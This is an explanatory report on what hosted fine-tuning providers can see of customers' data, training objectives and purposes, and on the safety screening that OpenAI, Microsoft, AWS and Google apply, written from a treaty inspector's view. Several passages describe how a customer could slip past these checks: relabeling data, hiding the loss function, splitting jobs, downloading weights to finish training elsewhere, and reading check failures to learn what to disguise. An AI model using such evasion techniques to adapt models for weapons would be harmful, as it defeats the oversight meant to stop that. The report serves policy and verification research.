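# What providers of hosted fine-tuning can see, and how much adaptation happens out of their sight

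## Two ways to adapt a model: a fine-tuning service or rented GPUs

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on a smaller set of data to change what it does or how well it does it. A company has two main ways to get a fine-tuned model. It can upload its data to a hosted fine-tuning service, which runs the training and provides the resulting model, or it can rent GPUs, the processors that do most AI training, and run the training itself with software it chooses. Most customers decide based on price and convenience. The choice matters more to anyone trying to check what people are adapting AI models to do, because a fine-tuning service receives the training data, while a company that only rents out GPUs normally never looks at it.

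### What fine-tuning changes

A language model consists of weights, usually billions of numbers, that determine what text it produces for a given input. A developer first trains the model by adjusting these weights on an enormous body of text, which is slow and expensive. Fine-tuning starts from the finished weights and adjusts them slightly. The original is called the base model and the result is called the tuned model.

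Suppose an insurance office wants a model to answer letters in its house style, with the claim number on the first line. Someone there writes fifty example conversations, each pairing a letter with the reply a good clerk would send. The office uploads the file to a fine-tuning service, chooses a base model and starts a job. The service runs through the examples, perhaps several times, adjusting the weights to bring the model's replies closer to the clerk's. The office gets back a tuned model that writes in the house style without being prompted to and retains most of the base model's knowledge.

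Fifty examples is a realistic number for a fine-tuning job. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets the minimum at ten and recommends starting with fifty good ones. Many jobs are larger. Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025), written for the university's researchers, describes one that uses 98,000 Reddit posts, each paired with the name of the forum it came from. The base model, Qwen3-8B from the Chinese company Alibaba, picked the right forum out of ten for 41 percent of the test posts. The tuned model did so for 78 percent, and the training cost less than $5.

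The insurance office used supervised fine-tuning, the most common method. Each prompt comes with a target answer, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to that answer, word by word. That probability is the training objective, the quantity that training increases or decreases. Other methods differ mainly in which objective they use.

Preference fine-tuning needs two answers to each prompt and a label identifying the better one. Training makes the model favor the better answer over the worse one by a wider margin than the base model did. The usual algorithm is direct preference optimization (DPO). Preference fine-tuning suits qualities such as tone, where people can easily say which of two replies they prefer but would struggle to write the ideal one.

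Reinforcement fine-tuning doesn't need target answers. The customer supplies prompts and a grader that scores answers. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes how the service samples several answers to a prompt, runs the grader on each, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A grader can be a simple check that two pieces of text match, a Python program, or another language model, and in OpenAI's version it returns a number between 0 and 1. OpenAI's worked example trains a model to answer questions about a company's security policy. Half of the score depends on whether the model correctly said "yes", "no" or "needs review", and the other half is a second model's rating of the explanation. Unlike the other methods, reinforcement fine-tuning doesn't improve the model if the base model never succeeds at the task, because there are no successful answers to reward.

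All of these methods can either change every weight in the model (full fine-tuning) or train an adapter, a small set of added weights, while the base model stays fixed. The usual way to build an adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For a table of weights *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA leaves *W* unchanged and trains two thin tables, *B* with 4,096 rows and *r* columns, and *A* with *r* rows and 4,096 columns. The model then computes with *W* + *BA* (up to a scaling constant) instead of *W*. At *r* = 32, the setting in the Stanford example, the thin tables hold 262,144 numbers, about 1.6 percent as many as *W*. Training so few numbers keeps the cost low. A finished adapter is often only a few hundred megabytes, according to Stanford RCpedia, and LoRA training can run on a single GPU.

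Who can adapt a model depends on who has its weights. The weights of a closed model, such as Google's Gemini, stay with its maker or the maker's cloud partners. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Qwen, Meta's Llama models or OpenAI's gpt-oss, and train it further. A customer can fine-tune a closed model only through a service that the maker runs or permits, but with an open-weight model the customer can use a service or do the work alone.

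### From full service to owned hardware

"A service or rented GPUs" is a simplification. The market offers several arrangements in between, and they differ in how much of the work the provider does. Starting with the most:

| Arrangement | Example | What the customer hands over | Who writes the training code | Where the tuned model ends up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service that tunes closed models | OpenAI; Gemini tuning on Google Cloud; Claude 3 Haiku on Amazon Bedrock | Data, settings, sometimes a grader | Provider | With the provider; the customer sends it queries |
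| Service that tunes open-weight models | Together AI; Google Cloud's tuning of Qwen and Llama | Data, settings, sometimes a base model | Provider | Often with the customer, as a download |
| Low-level training interface | Tinker, from the company Thinking Machines | Data and instructions for each training step | Customer writes the loop; provider writes what runs on the GPUs | With the customer, as a download |
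| Managed platform for the customer's own code | Vertex AI Training Clusters | A training program and data | Customer, often from a template | In storage that the customer controls |
| GPU rental | GPU machines at a cloud company | Whatever the customer loads onto them | Customer | Wherever the customer puts it |
| Owned hardware | A university or company cluster | Nothing | Customer | With the customer |

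The services for closed models require the least work from the customer. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes a web form where the customer picks a base model, points to a data file, sets the number of passes through the data and the size of the adapter, and starts the job. Google long sold this service as Vertex AI, but its documentation now uses the name Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. The models available for tuning tend to lag behind the makers' best. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* record the general release of tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash on November 20, 2026, two days after the release of Gemini 4 Neon. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, which covers Amazon's service for using and adapting models, lists only one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, which dates from March 2024. OpenAI is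 closing its self-serve fine-tuning service and will accept no new jobs from any customer starting January 6, 2027.

Fine-tuning services for open-weight models work much the same way for the customer, and the large clouds sell them alongside services for closed models. In March 2026, AWS added models from the gpt-oss, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families to SageMaker AI, another Amazon service where customers have no machines to manage (*Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026). Amazon Bedrock also offers reinforcement fine-tuning for open-weight models and lets customers write the grading code themselves (*Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs*, 2026).

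Providers of these services know less than providers of the closed kind, for two reasons. First, they may be tuning a model that somebody else has already altered. Together AI's *Overview* says customers can bring a model from Hugging Face, a public repository, if the company's own catalog lacks it, and Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* says customers can use their own version of a supported model. Second, customers can take the tuned model elsewhere. Together AI lets them download it and run it anywhere, and Google lets them export the tuned weights, after which the provider can't see how anyone uses the model. OpenAI, by contrast, runs every query to a model tuned on its service, because the weights never leave.

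With Tinker, the customer instead writes a short program that runs on an ordinary computer without a GPU and calls Tinker's servers one operation at a time. According to Thinking Machines' *Tinker* documentation, one call sends in data and a loss function (the formula for the training objective) and computes how the weights should change, a second updates them, and a third has the model generate text. The customer can therefore invent a training method that Thinking Machines has never seen, while the computation still runs on Thinking Machines' hardware. Tinker trains only adapters for open-weight models, and customers can download the weights. At the launch in 2025, VentureBeat quoted the researcher and OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy's estimate that users keep about 90 percent of the algorithmic control and avoid about 90 percent of the infrastructure trouble. Both figures are impressions,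 but his description of the tradeoff seems fair.

When a customer rents GPUs, the provider's role shrinks to keeping the machines running. Google's *End-to-end guide* shows how to tune the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, Google's open-weight model, on Vertex AI Training Clusters. Google supplies the recipe, and the training software is NVIDIA's NeMo toolkit. In a separate Google Cloud guide, the customer reserves machines with GPUs, packs its own training code into a container (a bundle of software that runs the same way anywhere) and launches it. That guide recommends the managed Gemini service to people who want to move quickly, and custom training to those who need deep customization or prefer open models.

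Google therefore appears at four of the six levels in the table and has different information about its customers at each. A rule requiring "cloud providers" to report suspicious fine-tuning would apply at all four. At some levels Google has the dataset on file in a known format, while at others it has only a customer's sealed container and a bill for GPU hours.

Some customers have good reasons to avoid hosted fine-tuning services. Stanford RCpedia tells researchers with restricted or sensitive data to fine-tune on the university's own clusters, because using a cloud service requires sending the data out. A hospital or a defense ministry would presumably reason the same way, so if a job doesn't appear on the hosted services, that is weak evidence that it is malicious.

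### Why an inspector would care

An inspector is an outside body, national or international, that judges whether someone is keeping a rule or agreement, such as a ban on adapting AI models for a certain class of weapon. Most thinking about how to verify AI rules starts from computing power, because the largest training runs need huge numbers of specialized chips, which are physical objects that inspectors can count.

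*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND and other institutions, describes six ways to check compliance, including security features in the chips, devices that tap the cables between them, and whistleblower programs. The paper deliberately limits these checks to activity that uses thousands of AI chips for multiple months, which leaves smaller-scale work alone and is one of its safeguards against verification turning into general surveillance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a data center whose chips are too few or too weak for large training runs could be exempt from further monitoring once inspectors have confirmed what is in it. The main worry is that developers might learn to join many small clusters into one large run.

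Fine-tuning falls below any threshold of this kind without anyone having to join anything. A $5 job is far too small to reach the threshold, and lowering it enough to cover such jobs would mean monitoring individual GPUs in universities and offices everywhere.

Baker and colleagues observe that, whatever the rule, much of verification consists of finding out which models, data and code somebody used and then testing them. For large training runs, they propose elaborate mechanisms to establish those facts, but many of these mechanisms do not exist yet. A hosted fine-tuning service already has the base model, the data and the training objective for every job it runs, because it can't do the training without them. It may be one of the few places where an outsider could see small-scale adaptation.

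Suppose a contractor starts with an ordinary civilian open-weight model that describes photographs. The contractor collects 2,000 aerial pictures, outlines the armored vehicles in each, and fine-tunes the model to report where the vehicles are, so that an attack drone can steer toward them. If the contractor uses a hosted service, the provider holds the pictures, the outlines and, at least for a while, the tuned model. If the contractor rents a GPU for the afternoon instead, the rental company has an account name and a charge for a few hours. Counting chips would not detect the job in either case.

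That example is invented, but people do fine-tune civilian models for military use. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) describe how their company, EdgeRunner AI, adapted OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b for American soldiers. They used language models to turn military documents and websites into 1.6 million training records, mostly questions with answers. The tuned model answers questions on subjects such as infantry work, battlefield medicine and cyber operations, but it does not control weapons. The company published the work openly.

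On a test of 5,000 general military questions, with both models at the middle setting for how long they reason, the tuned model made about 5 percent fewer errors than GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading closed model. The claim of parity on the other tests is weaker because they have only 142 to 446 questions each. On the smallest, which covers cyber operations, the tuned model made 39 percent more errors than GPT-5 at the same setting, and even that difference was not statistically significant. Still, fine-tuning brought a small model that runs on a soldier's own device close to a leading cloud model on specialized military knowledge.

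EdgeRunner's team did more than 40 full fine-tuning runs on a training pipeline it had set up itself. The base model and Axolotl, the open-source package used for the published results, were both free to download, so the company did not need to send its 1.6 million records to a fine-tuning service.

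## What a fine-tuning job reveals: data, training objective and purpose

A fine-tuning provider receives the training data and can usually work out the training objective. It has to infer what the customer wants the tuned model for, and often it can't. If EdgeRunner had sent its military records to a fine-tuning service, the model's purpose would have been obvious, but few jobs are that clear.

### The record of one job

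Take the insurance office again, and suppose it tunes a Gemini model through Google Cloud. Google Cloud recommends at least 100 to 500 examples, so the office writes fifty more letters with replies and starts the job. By the time the tuned model has answered its first real letter, Google has handled all of this:

| Stage | What Google has | What a reader could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The cloud project, the region and the account that the job runs under | Who the customer is, or at least which project ordered the work |
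| Setup | The base model, the method and, if the office chooses one, a name for the tuned model | Perhaps a hint, if the name is "claims-letters-v2" |
| Data | A file with 100 letters and 100 replies, and optionally a second file for checking progress | The line of business, the house style, the kinds of claims, probably some policyholders' names |
| Settings | Number of passes through the data, adapter size, learning rate | How strongly the office wants to change the model, but not in what direction |
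| Training | Progress measurements and checkpoints (copies of the model saved along the way) | Whether the model's replies are getting closer to the clerk's |
| Result | The tuned model, at an address on Google's servers | How the model answers any test question |
| Use | Each new letter and the model's reply | What the office does with the model, and how often |

The record exists whether or not anyone at Google looks at it, and the service needs most of it to run the job. The office can encrypt its files with a key it manages itself, but the training software still has to read the letters to train on them.

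The provider can learn very little from some of these entries. The name is optional, and Google assigns a random one if the customer leaves it blank. The settings look alike from job to job because Google advises customers not to change them the first time. Nearly all the useful information is in the data file and the later letters.

A provider can also learn from how jobs connect. An OpenAI customer can start a job from a model it tuned earlier, and the request must identify that model. Someone who split a suspicious dataset into five harmless-looking files and trained a model on them one after another would leave five linked jobs in the company's records.

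The account entry, by contrast, can contain little information about the customer. According to Thinking Machines' *Data Model & Permissions*, Tinker files each training run under a project and an organization and identifies users by email address. Anyone who signs up automatically gets a personal organization, which needs no name until the user wants to invite colleagues. The user can start training once the organization has a balance. If someone works alone, the provider may be able to identify them only by an email address and a payment.

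### The training objective

The data alone doesn't determine what a model learns. With the same letters from the office, a model becomes more courteous if the grader rewards courtesy and learns to turn claims down if the grader rewards that instead.

In supervised fine-tuning nobody writes the objective down, because every job has the same one: make the example answers more likely. Training minimizes a quantity called the loss:

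loss = −Σ *w*ᵢ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | everything before *x*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢ is the *i*-th token (a word or piece of a word) in a letter and its reply, and *p* is the probability that the model gives it. The factor *w*ᵢ is 1 for tokens in the reply and 0 for tokens in the letter, so the model learns to write only the replies. Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions* describes this setup for supervised training on Tinker. Anyone who has read the replies therefore knows the training objective. The objective can also be read from the file in preference fine-tuning, because the file marks the better answer in each pair.

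In reinforcement fine-tuning, the grader sets the objective. OpenAI's service ran the grader itself, so the customer had to put the whole grader into the job request. In OpenAI's security-policy example, each line of the training file holds a short question, such as whether the company has a dedicated security team, with a verdict and a one-sentence explanation. The grader's instructions include the fictional company's complete security policy, a five-step scoring scale, and sample answers with the score each one deserves. A reader would learn the topic from the training file, but would learn the company's name, how long it keeps deleted content and which kinds of half-right answer it would tolerate from the grader.

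Reinforcement fine-tuning also produces evidence as it runs. OpenAI publishes a log entry from step 10 of a real 20-step job. Its token counts imply that the model wrote about 500 answers in that step, with an average of 3,330 tokens of reasoning each, and the average score was 0.42 out of 1. If the other steps were of similar size, the job generated about 10,000 graded answers. OpenAI suggests starting with several dozen to a few hundred examples, so a provider can end up with much more data about the job than the customer uploaded.

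This service could tune only one model, o4-mini, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for both o4-mini and its tuned versions. Other companies, including Amazon, still offer the method.

With Tinker, the provider learns less about the training objective because the model generates its answers on Thinking Machines' servers but the customer's own program scores them. A Stanford laboratory, for example, used Tinker to train a Llama model to convert systematic chemical names into formulas, and VentureBeat reported that reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy from 15 to 50 percent.

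Suppose a prompt in a job like that asks for the formula of ethanol, and the model writes four answers, two right and two wrong. The customer's program scores each right answer 1 and each wrong answer 0. It then subtracts the average score, 0.5, from each score and sends the answers back with the resulting "advantages" of +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Training makes the answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.

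Thinking Machines receives the text, the advantages, the probabilities that the model gave to its own words, and the name of a standard loss from the company's list, but never the program that did the scoring. In the ethanol example this hardly matters, because anyone who knows some chemistry can see which answers earned positive advantages. With thousands of scored answers, a provider could presumably make a rough copy of the grader by training a model to predict the scores. That would work poorly if the scores depended on something outside the text, such as a flight simulator on the customer's computer.

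Customers can write their own loss instead of using a standard one, and Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* states that the formula never reaches the server. The method relies on calculus. Let ℓᵢ be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to token *i*, and let *L* be the customer's private formula, which depends on all the ℓᵢ.

1. The server computes the ℓᵢ and sends them to the customer's computer.
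2. The customer's computer works out *L* and its slopes, *g*ᵢ = ∂*L*/∂ℓᵢ, which measure how much *L* would change if each ℓᵢ changed slightly.
3. The customer sends back only the slopes.
4. The server trains on the sum Σ *g*ᵢℓᵢ, treating the slopes as fixed numbers.

This sum has the same gradient as *L* by the chain rule, so the model's weights are updated exactly as they would be with the private formula. This method takes 1.5 times as much computation and up to three times as long. Fireworks AI, another company that trains models for customers, offers the same arrangement, in which the loss function runs on the customer's side.

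How much this hides depends on the formula. One of Thinking Machines' examples is a multiple-choice question about the capital of France, with Paris as answer B. If the model currently splits its probability among the four letters as 10, 60, 20 and 10 percent, and the private formula is the negative logarithm of B's share, the slopes are 0.1, −0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Training pushes the sum down, so an answer with a negative slope becomes more likely. Someone at the provider who saw the question next to those four numbers would understand the aim at once. A formula that compares whole batches of answers would produce numbers that are much harder to interpret.

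Thinking Machines can still see the tuned model, because its own GPUs compute the weights. It can see how each training step changed them, though it may not be able to tell why the customer wanted that step.

### Purpose, tested on three datasets

OpenAI does ask customers to state a purpose when they upload a file. For these jobs, the required answer is "fine-tune".

The company Mantic used Tinker to train OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to forecast geopolitical, economic and technological events, according to Thinking Machines. The training used about 10,000 questions whose outcomes were already known and rewarded probability estimates that came closer to what happened. The data and objective make it clear that the model is meant to forecast accurately, but they don't show what the forecasts are for. An insurer, a hedge fund and a military general staff could all want such a model, and they could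 train it on the same questions with the same scoring rule.

In many cases, there is reason to expect the training file to reveal the customer's purpose. Training works best on examples that resemble the intended use, and OpenAI advises customers to make them as realistic as possible. The file is therefore often a sample of what the customer will later ask the model to do, and disguising the examples may make the tuned model worse. How much this helps the provider depends on how much a customer can disguise without making the model much worse. The three invented datasets below help to judge this. In each, the customer has taken the basic precaution of removing letterheads and place names.

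**Satellite images of vehicles.** A customer uploads 20,000 satellite images with a box around every vehicle and a label identifying it as a car, bus, truck or tracked vehicle. If the customer uses reinforcement fine-tuning, the grader will probably measure how closely the model's boxes match the customer's, usually by dividing the area where two boxes overlap by the total area they cover. Two boxes of 200 pixels each that share 150 pixels score 150/250, or 0.6. The provider can't tell from this score why the customer wants to find the vehicles.

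The label "tracked vehicle" covers excavators and bulldozers as well as tanks, so a careful reader couldn't infer a military purpose from it. A firm that sells investors estimates of construction activity would want exactly these four labels. A military customer could also replace "tracked vehicle" with "type 4" and keep the key to itself. The model would probably learn nearly as well, because the boxes would still mark which objects are type 4.

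The provider would learn much more about the purpose from later queries. Pictures of supermarket parking lots every Saturday suggest a retail analyst. If the customer instead sends pictures of one mountain valley every six hours, it could be someone watching troops, or an aid agency watching for refugee convoys near the front.

**Supply routes.** The second customer's file contains 5,000 planning problems. Each lists depots, trucks, deliveries and bridge weight limits, along with a good plan. The grader is a short program that rejects any plan that overloads a truck or bridge and scores the rest by tons delivered per hour. So far, the file and grader could have come from a supermarket chain.

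The program might also subtract points for roads on which the customer expects to lose trucks. Supermarkets don't normally plan for such losses, but armies and humanitarian organizations that bring food into war zones do, and both would need the same term in the formula. Cargo codes might distinguish the two, since "Class V" is the US military's code for ammunition, but the customer can replace the code with a number in a minute.

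This dataset is hard to judge because the later queries reveal no more than the training file does. If the customer numbers its towns instead of naming them, each query is a network of points with some quantities attached. The provider could read every query and still not know whether the trucks carry flour or artillery shells.

**Fire-control dialogues.** Fire control is the military term for aiming and directing weapons. This file contains 3,000 radio conversations in which an observer reports a target's position, a firing unit confirms it, and the observer corrects the shots. Anyone who read ten of them would recognize the subject.

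The purpose is less certain, because a video-game studio might want characters who talk like this, and an army might want a classroom exercise for new observers. The grader would look the same for these customers as for an artillery unit, since the right correction is the same in a game as in a battle. The required answer format wouldn't distinguish a game from an artillery unit either. OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning let customers specify the fields that the model had to fill in, and fields for bearing, elevation and number of rounds would suggest that another program acts on the answer, but that program could be a game engine. The queries could reveal the purpose, because a game sends thousands of conversations from players on a weekend evening, while a gun battery sends a few, with positions on a real front line.

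Whether a provider's record can settle a case thus depends heavily on how the rule is worded. A ban on training models with fire-control dialogues concerns content, so a reader could apply it to the file. The file might not be enough to apply a ban on models that direct real weapons, because that ban concerns use, and the studio's file and the battery's file might be identical. Rules about content are easier to check, but they would also prohibit the studio's training.

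When the data fits two uses equally well, the best remaining clue is often who holds the account. A provider would infer a different purpose from the same 20,000 pictures if they came from a missile manufacturer rather than a retail analyst. But the account record may contain only an email address and a payment, and a front company could supply a respectable name.

### When the tuned model leaves

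Queries sent to the tuned model after training were the best evidence about the satellite pictures and the fire-control dialogues. A provider receives these queries only if the customer runs the model on the provider's servers.

A customer who fine-tunes a closed model has to run it through the provider, which keeps the weights. This also lets the provider shut the tuned model down. OpenAI will retire GPT-4.1 and every tuned version of it on January 14, 2027. It is retiring these models because they are old, but a provider could use the same control to cut off a customer whose queries revealed a forbidden use.

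Tinker customers can download their fine-tuned models and use them elsewhere. Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints* describes the current procedure, in which one command saves the weights in a form for outside use and another returns download links. A helper program, documented in Thinking Machines' *tinker_cookbook.weights.download*, can also convert an ordinary training checkpoint. It can't download a checkpoint saved only for generating text, although Thinking Machines tells customers that they can download any checkpoint they have saved.

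The customer receives an adapter. Thinking Machines also supplies software that permanently merges the adapter into the base model by adding the small trained tables to the large original ones. The result is an ordinary model that runs on any suitable computer without Tinker or an internet connection.

Under Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use*, last updated on January 10, 2026, the company may let customers download "Available Weights", which are the weights of open models that it designates, along with a customer's changes to them. Customers may use the tuned models they download in their own environment for any lawful purpose. Read strictly, the definition covers only open models that existed on that date, but the current download instructions don't exclude later ones.

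The company's own models fall outside the definition unless it agrees otherwise in writing. That exclusion matters less than it did in January, because anyone can now download the company's first model, Inkling, and fine-tune it elsewhere. Thinking Machines released Inkling in July, offering it for fine-tuning on Tinker and putting the full weights on Hugging Face, as Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported.

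Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy*, dated July 15, 2026, applies to Inkling's weights and to any modified version, wherever the user runs them. It forbids using them to help create biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons with mass-casualty potential. It also forbids using them to plan or develop activities that present a risk of death or bodily harm, which on a literal reading would rule out steering an attack drone. Thinking Machines can't see how someone uses a downloaded model on a laptop in another country, so it has to rely on the customer's promise to follow the policy.

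Even after the download, Thinking Machines might still hold the training batches and the adapter, and it could in principle add the adapter to the base model and test the combination. But customers can limit how long the adapter stays there by setting an expiry time when they save a checkpoint. Thinking Machines' own example uses 24 hours. Deletion is permanent unless the customer's organization pays for backups. The company's terms commit it to keeping customers' content only as long as necessary to provide the service and obey the law.

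Even a provider that kept everything might not have the model a customer actually uses. A customer can download an adapter, train it further on a rented GPU and deploy the result, leaving the provider with only an earlier version. The contractor from the earlier example could tune a model on Tinker to outline all kinds of vehicles, which looks harmless, and then do the training on armored vehicles elsewhere.

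Thinking Machines also lets customers run their tuned models on Tinker's own servers, and many businesses will prefer that to managing GPUs. But a drone that has to find its target while the enemy jams its radio can't rely on a data center, so its maker needs the weights on board. The services a drone maker has least reason to choose are therefore those that keep the weights and could monitor a model in use.

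## What providers inspect in practice

When the insurance office uploads its hundred letters, Google holds them. The contract determines whether Google's staff may read them, and Google's procedures determine whether anyone does. It seems that people at providers usually don't read customers' datasets, though some providers use software to check the data for material such as hate speech and sexual content. Companies tend to describe data storage, access rights and review procedures in separate documents, so an inspector who learns that a provider holds a dataset and may examine it could easily assume that it has done so.

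### OpenAI: a check before training and a test afterwards

OpenAI keeps training files and fine-tuning jobs until the customer deletes them, and by default it keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse. Some business customers have zero data retention, under which OpenAI discards prompts and the model's replies after processing each request and normally leaves the customer's content out of its abuse logs. Fine-tuning isn't eligible for zero data retention, so these customers' training files stay on OpenAI's servers until the customer deletes them or they reach an expiry date the customer set.

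OpenAI's contract terms from February 2024 also let it process customers' personal data for "platform abuse, trust and safety monitoring" (OpenAI, 2024). A July 2026 copy of its access rule, archived by the website ConductAtlas, limits access to stored data to specialized contractors and employees who need the data for engineering support, abuse investigations or legal compliance. The rule lets these people read training files but doesn't require them to.

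OpenAI's known checks come before and after training. The evidence for the first comes from customers whose jobs it stopped. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reports that a job was refused for an "unsafe training file" with "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies". The customer had already run the file through OpenAI's public moderation model, which flagged nothing even at a threshold of 0.001. The same file had passed when the base model was GPT-3.5, but it failed with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. If the account is accurate, OpenAI screens training files with something stricter than its public tool, and the strictness depends on the base model.

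Another forum post, *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*, describes the system rejecting data that the same customer had used in earlier jobs without trouble. Sometimes it rejected the validation file, an optional second file for checking progress. The two complaints show that the check covers both the training and validation files, but they are too few to show how often such rejections happen.

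OpenAI describes the second check in its customer guide. After training, the company tests the tuned model in 13 categories:

- hate, threatening hate and threatening harassment
- violence
- sexual content and sexual content involving minors
- instructions for self-harm and expressions of intent to self-harm
- instructions for illicit acts
- propaganda
- advice that violates OpenAI's policies
- sensitive data and highly sensitive data

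Each category has its own pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model if too many of the tested examples in any one category fail. The guide gives no figures, but suppose OpenAI tested 200 examples for violence and allowed ten failures. It would block a model with eleven failures, even if the model passed every test in the other twelve categories.

The customer then gets a message listing the failed categories and can retrieve the details from the job's event log. OpenAI recommends using this information to decide what to fix before retraining. This is fair to the many customers who fail by accident, but a dishonest customer can use the same information to work out which part of the dataset to disguise.

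OpenAI will run these checks on few new models after it closes self-serve fine-tuning in January. On May 7, 2026, it closed the service to organizations that had never used it, and on July 2 to those that hadn't queried a tuned model in the previous 60 days.

### Microsoft: fixed thresholds and a one-word record

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud, Azure, and runs its own checks on fine-tuning there. It promises Azure customers that OpenAI can't see their training data, prompts or outputs. If an inspector asked OpenAI about a GPT model tuned on Azure, OpenAI would have no data to show, because Microsoft holds the records.

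One reason that Microsoft gives for the checks is to keep bad actors from adapting powerful models for malicious ends. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* sets out the procedure as it stood when GPT-4o was among the most advanced models that Azure customers could tune:

1. Before training, software checks the data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds material above a set severity, the job fails and the customer gets a message naming the categories.
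2. If the data passes, the service trains the model.
3. Before the customer can use the tuned model, software holds a simulated conversation with it and checks the replies for the same four kinds of content.
4. If the model produces harmful replies above an acceptable rate, Microsoft refuses to deploy it, names the categories and doesn't charge for the training.

Microsoft sells a similar test to customers who want to check their own applications. According to Microsoft, one GPT-4o model tries to provoke harmful replies from the application, and another labels the risk of each reply from very low to high. The compulsory test may well work the same way, since it uses Azure's built-in risk and safety metrics.

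Customers can't change the thresholds of the compulsory checks. Microsoft may let a company loosen the content filters on a deployed model, but those settings don't apply to the fine-tuning checks.

Microsoft logs only the test's result, "deployable" or "not deployable", and doesn't store training data for the evaluation. It repeats the rule about the log in its current data-privacy notice, whose last listed change dates from October 2025. The training file stays in the customer's Azure storage, where the customer can delete it at any time. An inspector who arrived after the deletion could learn that the model had passed, but not which prompts the test had used or how close the model had come to failing.

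Microsoft also monitors how customers use a deployed model, whether tuned or not. Algorithms search for signs of repeated abuse and may select a sample of prompts and replies, which other AI models review. Microsoft's employees can read only prompts and replies that the system has flagged or that belong to a suspicious pattern. An employee has to request specific items from a secured workstation, with a manager's approval.

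Microsoft lets approved customers switch off human review and the storage that goes with it. They can check in their account settings that logging is off. Automated review may continue, and if it finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may restrict the account or ask the customer to accept human review again.

### Amazon: a promise not to look, with exceptions

Amazon Bedrock follows a principle called zero operator access, which AWS defines as a design that leaves its operators no technical means of accessing customer data. This is stronger than a contractual promise not to look, which an employee can break. AWS gives this definition when describing Mantle, the software that runs Bedrock's models when customers query them, and doesn't extend it to training in that description.

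AWS also used to give customers a simpler assurance. In *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, it told them that Bedrock didn't store their inputs and outputs and that "there's no human access" to them. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, which is more recent, lists exceptions:

| Models or material | What AWS keeps | Who or what may examine it |
|---|---|---|
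| OpenAI's closed models | Traffic that a classifier has flagged, for up to 30 days | Automated systems |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All traffic, for up to 30 days | Automated systems, and possibly AWS staff if a classifier has flagged it |
| Images that appear to show child sexual abuse, with any model | The flagged image | AWS, which may report it to the authorities |

Some customers can avoid the first two rules. Eligible users of OpenAI's models may ask for zero retention, and members of a program for large enterprises have it for the two Claude models until December 31, 2026. AWS stores and reviews the data itself and doesn't pass it to OpenAI or Anthropic.

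AWS lists Amazon's own models, Meta's Llama models and Claude 3 Haiku as the ones Bedrock customers can fine-tune, and the retention rules apply to none of them. AWS also exempts the open-weight gpt-oss models from the rule for OpenAI's models. It therefore keeps the most data from the use of models that Bedrock customers can't adapt, while queries to tuned models apparently fall under zero operator access.

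These rules all concern the prompts people send to a finished model and its responses. The evidence that AWS also screens training files is a single error message in AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues*. According to the message, "automated tests flagged this fine-tuning job" because its materials may conflict with Anthropic's license terms. AWS advises the customer to compare the dataset with Anthropic's usage policies and to contact support if the problem persists.

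The troubleshooting guide has no similar message for Amazon's or Meta's models. The one documented test therefore covers only Claude 3 Haiku, and a customer who chose Llama wouldn't necessarily face it. AWS's *Monitor your model customization job* (2026) lists validation, data processing and training as the three stages of a job, and doesn't list a safety test of the tuned model.

If abuse detection finds a possible violation, AWS can also email the account holder to ask how the customer uses Bedrock, and it can suspend customers who don't answer. An answer would put the customer's stated purpose on record, though the customer could easily lie.

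### Google and Thinking Machines

Google Cloud's instructions for starting a Gemini tuning job include an optional evaluation of the tuned model. The customer chooses what it measures, and the example given is fluency. Google's software also processes the dataset and shows the customer a summary with some statistics. The listed steps don't include screening for forbidden content or a compulsory safety test.

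Thinking Machines' usage policy for its own models is closer to an inspector's concerns than the categories at OpenAI or Microsoft are. It prohibits mass-casualty weapons, plans that risk bodily harm, cyberweapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, and any use that violates export controls or sanctions. The policy doesn't describe any screening of data or testing of tuned models, but it gives an email address for reporting incidents.

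Together AI and Fireworks AI may or may not run their own checks. An inspector would have to ask them separate questions about training files, tuned models and later queries, since a provider can check any one of these without checking the others.

### Safety categories and prohibited uses

OpenAI and Microsoft mostly screen for content that would embarrass a company if its chatbot produced it, or that would hurt the reader. Neither company's list includes military use or the breach of a treaty. An inspector enforcing a ban on models that direct weapons would be looking for very different fine-tuning jobs from the ones these checks are likely to stop. The table applies the published categories to several jobs. All entries except the last row are estimates, because nobody has published results for such data.

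| Training data | Closest safety category | Would the check object? | Would the inspector? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial pictures with armored vehicles outlined | None | Probably not | Yes, if the model is for an attack drone |
| Supply routes with expected truck losses | None | Probably not | Perhaps, if an army is the customer |
| Fire-control dialogues | Violence | Possibly | Yes for an artillery unit, no for a game studio |
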